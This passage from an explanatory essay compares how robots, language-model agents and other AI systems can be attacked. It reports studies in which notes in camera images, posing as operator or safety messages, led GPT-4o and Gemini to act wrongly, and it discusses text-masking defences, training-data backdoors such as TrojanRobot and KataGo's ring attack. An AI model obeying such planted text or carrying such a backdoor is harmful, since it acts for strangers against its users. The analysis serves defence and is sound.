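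The differences between notes are more informative. A friendly greeting never caused the wrong choice, and neither did notes that only labelled a place, for example as a collection point. Notes presented as coming from an operator or a safety system succeeded between 57 and 80 per cent of the time against GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on how the user had phrased the task. One of these contained no order, only the false statement that the correct basket was out of use, and it succeeded 89 per cent of the time against GPT-4o and 82 per cent against Gemini. A human worker might reasonably believe such a note, because real workplaces have signs like it.

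When the user's command spelled out the sorting rule, the success rate of notes that proposed a different rule rose from zero to 20 per cent for GPT-4o and 38 per cent for Gemini. In 99.9 per cent of all successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note, so the models had read the text and acted on it. An adversarial pattern on a stop sign works differently, because it prevents the classifier from recognising the sign.

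These systems receive commands and camera images through separate inputs, each with its own encoder, but the encoders all feed one language model, and no interface restricts what they send it. Separate inputs alone did not protect the robots.

Samarakoon and colleagues also tried covering all text in the image before passing it to the model. This stopped every attack, but a robot that cannot read text cannot find a labelled shelf or tell two medicines apart. Telling the models to ignore text in the scene would have the same drawback. It also worked less reliably, cutting the attacks' success rate to 0.3 per cent for Gemini and 6.7 per cent for GPT-4o.

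### Training data as a way in

Outsiders can also influence a system before it is used, by adding to its training data. Schneier counts training data among the data that mixes with a language model's commands, but any system that learns can be attacked this way. Someone could add photographs to a plate reader's training set in which every plate with a certain sticker is labelled with the wrong number. The reader might then work normally except on plates with that sticker. Samarakoon and colleagues mention TrojanRobot, an attack of this kind on robots, in which a physical pattern triggers behaviour that the attacker planted during training.

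Such a trigger, called a backdoor, works like a secret command. It can let an outsider control a system that takes no language input, but only in ways the outsider prepared in advance. LeCun's hard-wired costs would be safe from this because they do not learn, but his perception networks do learn and so could be vulnerable. One of them, V-JEPA 2, was trained on a million hours of video, far more than anyone could check. The attack on video-generating world models similarly works through training data, since developers use the videos as demonstrations to train robots.

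Developers have more time to defend against poisoned training data than an agent has to deal with a hostile web page. They can choose their sources, remove suspicious items and test the system before release. KataGo is less exposed than most because it generates nearly all its own training games, but its developers also added positions that online players had found, so that it could better resist the ring attack. Outsiders' contributions can make a system safer, and a developer who refuses all of them gives up that protection.

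### What people would give up

A license plate reader can't look for "a red van with a ladder on the roof" unless an engineer builds in that ability, and nobody can ask KataGo, a Go program, to play less strongly against a child. Owners can change what such systems do only by using settings the designer provided or by retraining them. A language model can take on a new task as soon as someone describes it, which is the main reason companies use these models despite the risk.

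A designer could keep some of this convenience by letting the user give instructions in ordinary language and restricting outsiders to data in a fixed form. Such an accounts system could follow the instruction "pay the invoices under £500 on Friday" and read only the supplier's number, the amount and the date from each invoice. But it would miss a note from the supplier saying that the goods will arrive late and payment can wait.

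Acting on documents is harder to keep, because a machine that follows a manual or heeds a warning sign has to let strangers' words affect what it does. A different architecture could limit that influence but could not remove it without removing the ability. The table shows which failures each kind of system can suffer, leaving aside backdoors from training:

| System | Obeys a stranger | Misperceives a crafted input | Acts on false information |
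|---|---|---|---|
| Licence-plate reader | No | Yes | Yes, such as a copied plate |
| Go program | No | Yes, by misjudging the position | No, because the board shows everything |
| Planner with fixed costs and a pictured goal | No | Yes | Yes |
| Planner that takes its task from documents | Yes, within its guardrails | Yes | Yes |
| Robot steered by a vision-language model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Language-model agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
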